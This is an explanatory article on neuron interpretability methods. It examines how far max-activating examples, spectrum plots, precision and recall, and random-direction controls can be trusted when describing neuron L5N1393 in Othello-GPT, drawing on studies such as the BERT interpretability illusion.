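Positions where the rules predict different activity can be used to test them, and 50 games contain plenty. By the same rough model, C0 is legal only through other lines in about 390 of 3,000 positions. In about 94, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, but C0 is already occupied. If L5N1393 stays inactive in both groups, both broader rules are wrong. Few of these positions would appear among the ten strongest, so a researcher has to search for them.

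### How independent are the two readings?

The strongest positions and the input weights suggest the same line. Nanda describes the two methods as "somewhat uncorrelated" and argues that an explanation is probably right if several rough methods lead to it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both methods could go wrong for the same reason. Suppose each method misleads researchers about one neuron in ten. Both would mislead them about one neuron in a hundred if the errors are independent, but the figure could be as high as one in ten if the errors have a common cause.

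The average board comes only from the neuron's activations and the true state of the squares, while the comparison of weights needs a probe but not the neuron's activations. A few unusual games could therefore distort the average board without affecting the weights.

However, both methods depend on which features occur together in random games. For example, a corner can only be filled if a neighbouring square is, so a probe trained to detect one may partly detect the other. If L5N1393 responded to a feature that usually accompanies an opposing disc on D1, such discs would be common in its strongest positions. The probe's direction for D1 might also include this feature, and then both methods would give the same wrong answer.

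The layer 4 neurons whose output weights seemed to mark single squares as blank are an example of a misleading probe. Nanda was excited about them at first, but later doubted that the network would need layer 4 for such an easy task. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe on the residual stream after the first set of attention heads could tell blank squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% before those heads.

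The layer 4 neurons' output weights match the final matrix's vectors for moves on those squares more closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. Nanda attributes this to the probe being trained on the residual stream after layer 6, when the network has largely computed which moves are legal. A square with a high logit is almost certainly blank, so the probe could use the logit to detect blankness, and its "blank" directions would then partly be "this move is legal" directions. Nanda also considered that the network itself might use overlapping directions, because only blank squares can be legal moves.

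The same probe supplied the "blank" direction for C0 in the reading of L5N1393. A match with that direction could mean that the neuron responds to C0 being empty, or to early signs that C0 is a legal move, some of which the layer 4 neurons may have added. C0 would be blank in the strongest positions in both cases, so the boards cannot distinguish between them. One check would be to compare the neuron's input weights with the "blank" direction from a probe trained after the first attention heads, before the network can have computed much about legal moves.

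The two methods support "D1 theirs, E2 mine" better than they support "C0 blank", because the editing experiments showed that later layers use the "mine" directions.

### The conflict over D1

The strongest positions and the input weights are both evidence about the neuron's firing condition. Gerstner and Schütze call such analyses input-centred, and analyses of a neuron's effect output-centred. On the output side, direct logit attribution multiplies the neuron's output by the vector u_m that the final matrix holds for each move m:

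direct effect on move m = a · (w_out · u_m)

These effects leave out the final layer normalisation, which only changes the scale. L5N1393 has a large positive effect on C0, as expected for a neuron that detects a line making C0 legal. But it also has a small positive effect on D1. If the proposed rule is right, D1 holds an opposing disc whenever the neuron fires, so it cannot be a legal move. Nanda called this "wildly inconsistent" with the rule and did not resolve it.

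The conflict may have a harmless explanation. The final matrix's vectors for different moves need not be perpendicular, and if those for C0 and D1 overlap, a neuron that raises C0 will also raise D1 slightly. Training would do little to correct this, because the network gives illegal moves very low scores. Raising the logit of a typical illegal move by 1 increases its probability from about 0.0017% to 0.0045%, which hardly worsens the prediction. A researcher could test this by checking whether other neurons that raise C0 also raise D1.

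Later layers may also cancel or outweigh the neuron's direct boost to D1, leaving D1's final logit unchanged or lower. Direct logit attribution leaves out the neuron's effects through layers 6 and 7, and the patching experiment showed that these indirect effects can be large. Patching L5N1393 again and recording the logit of D1 as well as C0 would show the total effect, at least in that position.

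A third possibility is that L5N1393 also fires in positions where D1 is blank and legal, and raising D1 would be useful there. The neuron would then respond to more than one pattern, with the line from C0 producing the highest activations. The 30 strongest positions cannot rule this out, because D1 was occupied in all of them.

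## What do the neuron's weaker activations add?

The 30 positions that activate L5N1393 most strongly make up 1% of Nanda's sample. A researcher has to look at the other 99% to find out whether the neuron also fires on boards without the diagonal line, and whether it fires every time the line appears.

### Precision and recall

If the positions that activate a neuron most strongly all share a feature, the feature is usually present when the neuron activates strongly. But these positions don't show how often the neuron activates when the feature is present, because they exclude any position where the feature is present and the neuron is inactive.

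Take three invented neurons and a sample of 3,000 positions, 120 of which contain the line C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine. Neuron A fires on all 120 and nowhere else. Neuron B fires on 40 of the 120 and nowhere else. Neuron C fires on all 120 with an activation of 2, and also on 280 positions without the line, with an activation of 0.2. Three measures describe the differences between them:

precision = firings with the feature / all firings

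recall = firings with the feature / all cases of the feature

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Invented neuron | Top 30 with the line | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires on exactly the 120 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: fires on 40 of the 120 | 30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C: fires on the 120 and weakly on 280 others | 30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A plain average would give neuron B a score of 0.67, although the neuron misses two thirds of the lines.

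Many published descriptions of neurons have only passed the test in the second column. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call it perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description: researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This amounts to measuring precision at a very strict cut-off. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity recall and the other one precision, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. F1 is the same either way.)

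Their example is a neuron that fires only on pets and is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it scores as well as "pet". The test therefore can't detect a description that is too broad. For L5N1393, "C0 is a legal move" is too broad in the same way if the neuron responds to only one of the lines that make C0 legal.

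Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures in two ways: deleting half of a concept's labels at random, and adding labels to inputs that lack the concept. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. For neuron A, deleting 60 of the 120 labels lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1, while adding 120 false labels lowers recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1. F1 falls to 0.67 both times. F1 and the correlation between activation and concept are two of only five measures that passed.

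Mixing the strongest inputs with some random ones is a common compromise, but it failed. Neuron B shows how this can happen. It stays inactive on 80 positions with the line, but a random sample of 30 positions would include fewer than one of these on average.

Precision and recall also depend on the activation at which a neuron counts as firing. In *Ponderings on OthelloGPT*, Mandal (2024) tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when looking for layer 0 neurons that track blank squares. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. With a threshold of 1, neuron C would have perfect precision and recall.

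### How a spectrum plot works

A spectrum plot shows all of a neuron's activations, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold. The researcher collects the activations over many games, checks each position for the proposed feature, and plots two histograms, one for positions with the feature and one for positions without it. If the neuron responds to this feature alone, the first histogram should lie at high values and the second near zero. Neuron B's first histogram would have two humps, with two thirds of the positions near zero. Neuron C's second histogram would have a small hump at 0.2.

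Nanda took the method from two studies of image networks. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves of one orientation. They divided its activations into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number of images from each bin. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations.

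The strongest activations came from clear curves. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly turned, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The strongest images alone would have shown that the neuron responds to curves, but not that a badly misaligned curve inhibits it more than an image without one.

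Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the same approach on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images from different activation levels. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images with weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

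These studies estimated how common each kind of image is at a given activation. A spectrum plot instead shows how activations are distributed for a given feature. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common the feature is, which is hard to measure when people have to label the images.

Cammarata and colleagues did not publish precision and recall for their neuron because it fired in only 11% of cases, so even a small rate of labelling errors among the rest could outnumber the true curves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a curve and a neuron fires on exactly those. If the labeller also marks a curve in 2% of the other 9,900, there are 198 false curves, and the neuron's recall appears to be 34% instead of 100%.

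Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem, because a program can check every board for the line without labelling errors, and checking a million positions takes almost no compute. Nanda gives this as one reason for studying neurons in this network.

### The plot for L5N1393

Nanda made a spectrum plot for L5N1393 with the diagonal line as the feature. Almost all high activations came from positions with the line, but many other positions with the line had negative activations. The line is therefore necessary but not sufficient for L5N1393 to fire strongly.

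The first result covers many more positions than the 30 strongest. It counts against the idea that L5N1393 fires strongly whenever C0 is legal, or whenever D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. It also makes it unlikely that the neuron fires strongly when D1 is blank, which was one possible reason for its small positive effect on the D1 logit. The neuron may still fire weakly in such positions, because Nanda's conclusion only concerns high activations.

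The second result could not have come from the positions that activate the neuron most strongly. Like neuron B, L5N1393 often does not respond when the line is present. Nanda did not calculate the recall, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The heights of the two histograms are easy to misread because Nanda scaled each one to add up to 100%, although positions without the line are far more common. Neuron C would have activations above zero in all of the positions with the line and in fewer than 10% of those without it. The two groups would look well separated, yet 70% of those activations would come from positions without the line. The plot's logarithmic scale makes small bars visible but doesn't correct for the sizes of the groups.

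### What a negative activation means

Nanda doesn't specify in the description of the plot whether the values are from before or after GELU. "Activation" normally means the value after GELU, and Mandal's code for a later study of Othello-GPT uses the stored post-GELU values. Nanda's plot probably shows post-GELU values too, but this evidence is indirect.

The main finding is the same in both cases, because GELU never changes the sign of its input. A negative activation means the input was below zero, so the neuron did not fire.

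A plot of the neuron's values after GELU can't show how close it came to firing. GELU dips below zero, so two very different negative inputs can produce the same output. Inputs of −0.1 and −2 both give about −0.046, although the first is much closer to making the neuron fire. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the values before their network's activation function, which sets all negative values to zero, because these show how near a neuron is to firing. Plotting the values before GELU would help with L5N1393 too. If its negative values with the line present were mostly close to zero, a slightly weaker version of the proposed rule might be enough. Values far below zero would mean that something suppresses the neuron.

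When a neuron's activation is negative after GELU, the neuron still adds its output vector to the residual stream, but with the sign reversed and the length multiplied by at most 0.17. A neuron that raises C0 when it fires therefore lowers C0 very slightly when its activation is negative.

### What else might the neuron need?

Nanda concluded that L5N1393 might still be monosemantic, but represent a more specific feature than the line. The missing condition could involve other squares, or something outside the 64% of the input weights that the probe's directions account for. Errors in the network's representation of the board are a less likely explanation. If the network gets each square right 99.6% of the time, as the probe does at layer 6, it would get at least one of the three squares wrong in only about 1.2% of cases.

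As a next step, Nanda proposed taking the positions with the line and comparing those where the neuron's activation is most positive with those where it is most negative. A researcher can do this by subtracting one group's average board from the other's, using the average boards described earlier. Both groups have C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine, so these three squares cancel out. Any square that still differs clearly is a candidate for the missing condition. The same comparison works for the move number or the square just played. Because it searches through many possible differences, the researcher should check the revised rule on new games.

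If the revised rule gave a cleaner plot, Nanda would have changed the neuron's activation, for example by replacing it with its average over many positions (mean ablation). If the rule is right and the neuron helps the model predict C0, this change should lower the logit of C0 when the rule's conditions hold and hardly affect it otherwise.

Nanda hoped someone else would finish the analysis, but no published study appears to have applied all of these steps to L5N1393. Later studies of the network have mostly examined other neurons or fitted rules to many neurons at once. Mandal, for instance, studied how the first layers detect blank squares.

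*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes an attempt at a similar test for a group of neurons. Its author found neurons that seemed monosemantic and fired when particular discs needed to be flipped. The author then tried to sort all such neurons and removed every neuron except the relevant ones, but the network no longer flipped the discs correctly. This shows that convincing examples don't guarantee that an intervention will go as expected. The descriptions could still be right, because the list of neurons may have been incomplete, or removing so many others may have disrupted the network in unrelated ways.

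### Rare features and weak activations

A spectrum plot can miss a second feature if it is rare. Suppose L5N1393 also responded to a pattern that occurs in three of 3,000 positions. Those three would be about 0.1% of the positions without the line, and a reader could easily take them for noise. A pattern that never occurs in the sample won't appear in the plot at all, just as it won't appear among the strongest positions.

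Looking at the outliers one by one can reveal such a pattern, and a larger set of games can confirm it. Goh and colleagues had a similar problem with the Trump neuron. Images about black and gay rights gave strongly negative activations, but the sample contained only four. They searched the web for 20 more, choosing the images before looking at the activations. These also reliably gave negative values, roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. For Othello-GPT, a program could generate random games and keep only the positions with the rare pattern.

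Researchers also have no agreed way to decide when a neuron is monosemantic. Nanda considers it unreasonable to require that every activation with the feature be higher than every activation without it. He thinks it matters more whether the exceptions help the network predict moves or contribute nothing on average, and a histogram can't show which is true.

A rough substitute is to weight each firing by its strength. Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation value by its frequency to estimate how much each part of the activation range contributes to a curve neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output, even though the neuron fired weakly or not at all most of the time. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

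The choice of measure can greatly change how a neuron is rated. The line is present in only 30% of neuron C's firings, but these firings are ten times as strong as the others and account for 81% of its total activation. The correlation between its activation and the presence of the line is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For neuron B, the correlation is only 0.57 if its activation is the same each time it fires. Yet the two neurons have about the same F1 score. Someone who wants to know what neuron C mainly contributes can probably ignore its weak firings, unless later layers are sensitive to them.

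### Testing descriptions outside the top range

Most features of text and images can't be checked with a few lines of code, so researchers who test descriptions of neurons in other networks rely on human or AI judges. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested whether descriptions based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also fit inputs that activate it somewhat less. They used 150 random neurons from three layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

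The researchers' method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's input weights into components. A language model describes each component from the words it matches and the texts that activate it most, then combines the descriptions into one. The researchers compared these combined descriptions with those from MaxAct++, an earlier method that starts from the inputs that activate the whole neuron most. An AI judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted it as a tie if the judge's two answers differed.

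ROTATE's lead was largest on the texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of the comparisons, depending on the layer. A second competing method, which combined the 20 strongest inputs with the words that the neuron's weights match, nearly tied with ROTATE on the 100 strongest texts but did worse on ranks 100 to 500. Descriptions based on the strongest inputs were therefore relatively weaker on texts just below the top 100.

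This is still far from a test of the neuron's whole range, because even rank 500 is near the top in a large collection of text. The judge also saw only texts that activated the neuron, so a description that was too broad would not have lost points for covering texts that don't activate it. In the pet example, "animal" would score well on this test.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the descriptions of single components in the opposite direction, by having a language model write 40 texts that matched a description and 40 that did not. The description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more on average. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer. Because the test compares averages, a description can pass even if many of the matching texts leave the neuron inactive, as the line does with L5N1393.

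Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did cover the whole range of activations, using image networks. They measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and human judgements of whether the described concept was present. Having three people judge every image would have cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. The researchers instead chose more of the images likely to affect the result, then reweighted the judgements to correct for this selection, which cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and a statistical correction for their errors cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, these methods reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

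The best descriptions overall came from a method that represents a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It did better than recent methods in which a language model describes a neuron after examining images that strongly activate it. We can't tell why from this study, because the methods differ in more than their choice of images, and numerical weights help when descriptions are scored by correlation. Still, a weighted sum can express that a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, whereas a single phrase for its strongest inputs usually leaves out the weaker response.

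## Can the strongest examples suggest a function that the neuron does not have?

The 30 strongest positions and the spectrum plot for L5N1393 both come from games of random legal moves. Nanda warned that strongest examples can cause "interpretability illusions". The term comes from a study of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. One unit seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of texts and an unrelated meaning in another.

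### One unit with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for units that respond to a recognisable concept. BERT represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in this vector as a neuron. They ran BERT on a collection of sentences, sorted the sentences by the number at one position, and read those with the highest values.

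The top sentences for unit 221 differed between collections of text, although the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, so the unit appeared to detect song titles, or perhaps the wording of such questions. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

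### The blind comparison

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia in general and 198,085 from novels. They chose 25 units at random and took the ten sentences that activated each unit most strongly.

They also made two kinds of control sets. For the first, they drew 33 random directions, each a vector of 768 random numbers, and took the ten sentences whose vectors had the largest dot product with each direction. For the second, they drew ten sentences at random, 29 times.

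Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was drawn at random. A pattern was a topic, word or feature of sentence structure shared by at least three of the ten sentences.

| | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of BERT | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
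| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

The patterns in the sentences that activated each unit most strongly are real, because random sentences rarely showed them. But the patterns appeared as often for random directions as for BERT's own units, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a unit has a special role in the network. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

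*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the study reports no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the 95% interval for the difference between units and random directions extends about 20 percentage points either way, so BERT's units could be somewhat better or worse than random directions. Both differ from random sentences by far too much for the gap to be chance.

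### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the collections, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from. A unit's top sentences in each collection therefore come from the edge of a different region. Pooling the collections would not reliably solve this. When the researchers compared a unit's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one collection and omit the pattern in the other.

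The different regions explain why the patterns change. The patterns themselves may arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Sentences about one topic therefore form a cluster, and the top sentences in almost any direction may come from a single cluster. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city may look alike because they belong to one estate, even if houses in general don't look more like them the further north one goes.

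To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for units with a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than for units without one (0.010). They concluded that the patterns come mainly from clusters. The evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns is stronger than the evidence that they are the main source, because both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1 and the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four collections.

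A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many units. In the Quora collection, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing that 1%, or even the most unusual 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is that people see patterns where there are none. The six annotators differed widely, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

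The study still found that some of BERT's units track something in all four collections, though most of the relationships it found hold only in some of them. For each unit and each of 915 common words or word parts, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs, compared with about 0.5% if the results in the four collections were independent.

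### How much of this applies to Othello-GPT?

BERT's 768 units correspond to the 512 coordinates of Othello-GPT's residual stream, not to its MLP neurons. An MLP neuron applies GELU to one particular dot product, so its input weights mark a direction that the network uses in its computation, whereas a single coordinate of the residual stream has no such role. The similar results for BERT's units and random directions are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons. The illusion could still occur, because it only requires sorting inputs by a dot product, and ranking positions by L5N1393's activation does that.

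Finding patterns in Othello depends less on annotators' imagination, because a program can count how often any combination of squares occurs. But a lenient standard would produce false patterns. Under the earlier rough model, a given combination of one blank square, one theirs and one mine has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in at least three of ten random boards. More than 600 of the roughly 205,000 possible combinations would therefore pass the BERT study's standard of three in ten. Even among the 304 three-square lines that can make a move legal, about one would pass. The pattern for L5N1393 met a much stricter standard, since D1 was theirs and E2 was mine in all 30 positions.

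The choice of data is also less of a problem for Othello-GPT, because researchers can sample from the same random process that produced the training games. BERT's training text came from Wikipedia and books, and unit 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each, so a sample from only one of them isn't enough. Random Othello games have no such parts, although Nanda's sample was slightly narrower than the training data because he left out games with passes and games of fewer than 60 moves.

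Positions form clusters, as sentences do, because positions from the same game resemble each other. A researcher can look for the equivalent of the Snoop Dogg question by counting how many neurons have the same position among their strongest examples. If a position is among the strongest examples for hundreds of neurons, its details are poor evidence about any one of them.

### Squares that fill together

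The rules of Othello also create false patterns. To play on the corner A0, a player has to flank a disc on one of its three neighbours, A1, B0 or B1, so at least one of these squares is filled whenever A0 is.

Suppose a neuron responds only to a disc on A0. B1 might be filled in 90% of the neuron's strongest positions and in 50% of all positions. Subtracting the average board would leave a difference of +0.4 for B1, so the neuron would seem to respond to both squares. The subtraction fails because A0 is filled in the strongest positions but blank in most of the positions they are compared with.

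A better test uses only positions with a disc on A0 and compares the neuron's activations when B1 is filled and when it is blank. If the activations are about the same, the neuron probably doesn't respond to B1.

The same reasoning applies to L5N1393. A player can move to D1 only by flanking a disc on C1, C2, D2, E1 or E2, because the board has no square beyond D1's other three neighbours. At least one of those five squares is therefore filled whenever D1 is, so even a neuron that responded only to an opposing disc on D1 would often have a disc on E2 in the positions that activate it most strongly.

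This could explain why E2 is usually filled, but not why it was "mine" all 30 times. If the opponent had just played D1 by flanking along that diagonal, E2 would have flipped to "theirs". Correlations like this are more likely to cause errors about whether a square is filled than about who owns it.

### Full boards late in the game

A neuron that detects only one line can seem to respond to discs all over the board if it fires late in the game, when boards are fuller and long lines are more common.

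Let f be the share of playable squares that are filled. If squares are independent and each disc is equally likely to be mine or theirs, a line of n squares (one blank, the rest filled in a particular way) has the probability

P = (1 − f) · (f/2)^(n−1)

This is highest when f = (n − 1)/n. Over a whole game, the average share of filled squares in positions with the line is n/(n + 2), which is always more than the usual 50% for a line of three or more squares:

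| Squares in the line | Line is most common around move | Average share of squares filled | Excess over the usual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 60% | +10 points |
| 5 | 48 | 71% | +21 points |
| 8 | 52 or 53 | 80% | +30 points |

If a neuron detects one line of eight squares, its strongest examples would also have about 80% of the other squares filled, although the neuron responds to none of those squares.

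Matching positions by move number corrects for this. If n_i is the number of moves played in position i, and F_n(q) is the share of games in which square q is filled after n moves, the matched difference is

ΔF_matched(q) = (1/k) Σ [ |s_i(q)| − F_(n_i)(q) ]

The same formula works for "mine" and "theirs" if s_i(q) replaces |s_i(q)| and M replaces F. In games without passes, matching by move number also ensures that the same colour is about to move.

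Computing a separate baseline for each move number takes more games than computing a simple average board. Fifty games contain only 50 positions for each move number, so the baseline for one square can have a standard error of up to 0.07. With 2,000 games, the maximum falls to about 0.01.

Cao and colleagues used this kind of control on the network's residual stream, though not on single neurons. They measured how far the stream after layer 5 moves from one turn to the next to test whether illegal moves change this distance. They subtracted the average for the same move number in 2,000 legal games from each distance, then divided the result by the standard deviation.

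A researcher could standardise a neuron's activations in the same way before ranking them, but if the neuron almost never fires at move 10, its standard deviation there is tiny, and a trivial activation would rank near the top. Matching the boards after an ordinary ranking avoids this problem. Both methods hide any real response to the move number, and some neurons in this network do respond to it, so a researcher should look at the unmatched results too.

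### A second feature that never reaches the top

The positions that activate a polysemantic neuron most strongly may show only one of its features. Suppose a neuron responds to two different lines, each present in 94 of 3,000 positions. The first line gives an average activation of 3 and the second an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second line accounts for half of the neuron's firings and 40% of its total activation. Yet on average only 0.6 of the 30 strongest positions would contain the second line, and the ten strongest would almost never include such a position.

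If one such board did appear, a reader would probably dismiss it as an exception. A larger sample wouldn't help a reader who looks at the top 1%, and it would make things worse for one who always looks at the top ten.

The solution is to sample from the whole range of firing strengths. *DECODE* (2026) does this for features of language models by dividing the examples that activate a feature into four groups by strength and taking five from each. For the invented neuron, the two stronger groups would be mostly boards with the first line and the two weaker groups mostly boards with the second, so a reader would see about ten of each.

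Even then, a single description or average board would blend the two lines. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore sorts a feature's inputs into clusters and allows several descriptions per feature. As controls, it also tests features with descriptions written for other features and with descriptions that came from random sentences. Both kinds of description predicted the features' activations hardly better than chance, so the method's normal scores are not just a result of vague descriptions that fit anything.

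For Othello-GPT, a researcher could cluster the boards on which a neuron fires and average each cluster separately. This would help most with neurons that respond to several lines for the same move.

For L5N1393, the boards with weak activations are the ones to cluster, since the spectrum plot leaves room for a second feature there.

### What would random directions show?

The random-direction control from the BERT study is easy to run on Othello-GPT. A researcher draws a vector of 512 random numbers, computes its dot product with the normalised residual stream at layer 5 for every position, and averages the boards from the top 1%. The researcher can leave out the bias and GELU, because they don't change the ranking of positions where a neuron fires. Someone who doesn't know which average boards belong to real neurons then looks for patterns.

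A rough calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose a random direction gives each square q a random weight w_q, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the dot product is the sum of w_q · s(q) over the 60 playable squares. Each s(q) has a variance of about 1/2, and the top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The average board is then

M(q) ≈ 2.67 · (w_q / 2) / √(60 / 2) ≈ 0.24 · w_q

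The largest of 60 random weights is typically around 2.5 in absolute value, so the square with that weight would average about 0.6 or −0.6. This average is well above the noise for 30 independent positions, and several other squares would stand out nearly as much. A reader could easily make up a rule about them.

L5N1393's average board is much sharper, with D1 at −1 and E2 at +1. In the rough model, a square that averages 0.6 is "mine" in about 64% of the strongest positions. If the 30 positions were independent, the chance of it being "mine" in all of them would be less than 1 in 500,000. If they came from a few games and amounted to only three independent positions, the chance would be 26%. Testing random directions on the same 50 games would settle the question, because repeated games would affect them in the same way as the neuron.

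The random directions should also depend on the board as much as the neuron does, but the probe's subspace accounts for only about 24% of a random vector, compared with 64% for L5N1393. A direction that depends little on the board would give a blurred average board and make the neuron look better than it should. A fairer control would mix random vectors from inside and outside the subspace to reach the same 64%.

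No published study appears to have compared Othello-GPT's neurons with random directions. As a related control, Li and colleagues trained their probes on a network with random weights. Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong on about 27% of squares in that network, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Even an untrained network preserves some information about past moves, so its neurons might show patterns too, especially for whether a square is occupied.

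Similar controls have raised doubts about a newer method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built versions that restricted either the features' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the BERT illusion alongside a finding that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features even for transformers with random weights.

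### A second source of games

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For Othello-GPT, games between expert players are the obvious second source. Li and colleagues collected 140,526 of them from two websites, and these games were not in the training data of the network trained on random play.

Squares are correlated differently in expert games than in random ones. A corner disc can never be flanked, so it is safe for the rest of the game, and good players try not to give their opponents access to a corner. Squares that usually fill together in random games may therefore fill at different times in expert games. If D1 is also theirs and E2 is also mine in the expert-game positions where L5N1393 fires most strongly, the pattern is less likely to be a by-product of random play. The strongest positions should be selected separately from each set of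 games, since one set might otherwise supply all of them, as in the BERT study.

A different result would be harder to interpret, because the neuron might respond to something broader than the line, or the network might represent the board less accurately in games unlike those it was trained on. So the researcher should first check that the network still predicts legal moves and that the probes still work.

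The network that Li and colleagues trained on expert games can't serve as a substitute. It has different weights, so its neuron 1393 in layer 5 is unrelated to the one Nanda studied. It also learned the rules less well, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that this network can treat a move as legal after one opening and as illegal after another that leads to the same board. Its neurons' activations may depend on the order of moves, which an average board cannot show.

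None of the studies of single neurons in Othello-GPT described so far reports a test on expert games or a comparison matched by move number. Singh and colleagues come closest to a matched control. When they tested neurons for one line of three squares, they chose for comparison another line that made the same move legal and was equally far from the centre of the board. This partly controls for how early the squares fill, but it doesn't match the positions.

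### Correlations that more games cannot separate

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list three problems with strongest examples. Readers may see human concepts that the model doesn't use, the choice of dataset can mislead them, and even arbitrary directions often get a plausible explanation. They attribute many of these problems to the evidence being only correlational. They consider a description of a neuron a hypothesis until someone tests it, and say researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

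The early probes for black and white illustrate the first problem, although in that case the strongest positions helped correct the mistake.

Some correlations in Othello will remain however many games a researcher collects. A0 is never filled while A1, B0 and B1 are all blank, so no legal game can show how a neuron would respond to that board. To find out, the researcher would have to change the residual stream directly. In their original experiments, Li and colleagues edited the network's representation this way to match boards that no legal game can produce, and the network still predicted moves that fit the altered board.

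To test a neuron in layer 5, a researcher could edit the residual stream just before that layer so that the neighbours appear blank while A0 stays filled, and measure the neuron's activation. If the activation stays high, it doesn't depend on the neighbours being filled. If it drops, the result is ambiguous, because the probe's directions for a corner and its neighbours may overlap, so the edit may have partly erased the corner too.

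## Do neurons that fire on the same pattern have the same effect?

Editing the residual stream can show what makes a neuron fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to determine both for single neurons in Othello-GPT. They searched for neurons that detect board patterns, then removed them to see how the predicted moves changed. Some of these neurons raise the probability of the move that their pattern makes legal, and others lower it.

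### Neurons as yes/no classifiers

Lin's team treated each neuron as a classifier whose output is positive when its activation is above a threshold, and compared the outputs with the true boards in 60,000 positions, or about 1,000 games. They looked for neurons that detect a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such a neuron has to fire on each pattern in the group (high recall) and on almost nothing else (high precision for the group as a whole). They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, which is 3.7% of the network's neurons, or about ten for each playable square.

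Without the restriction to one move, the search would have found neurons that detect nothing. Some neurons have a non-zero activation at every move of every game. Almost every position contains at least one of the 1,036 patterns, so a neuron that always fires is a nearly perfect classifier for "some pattern is present".

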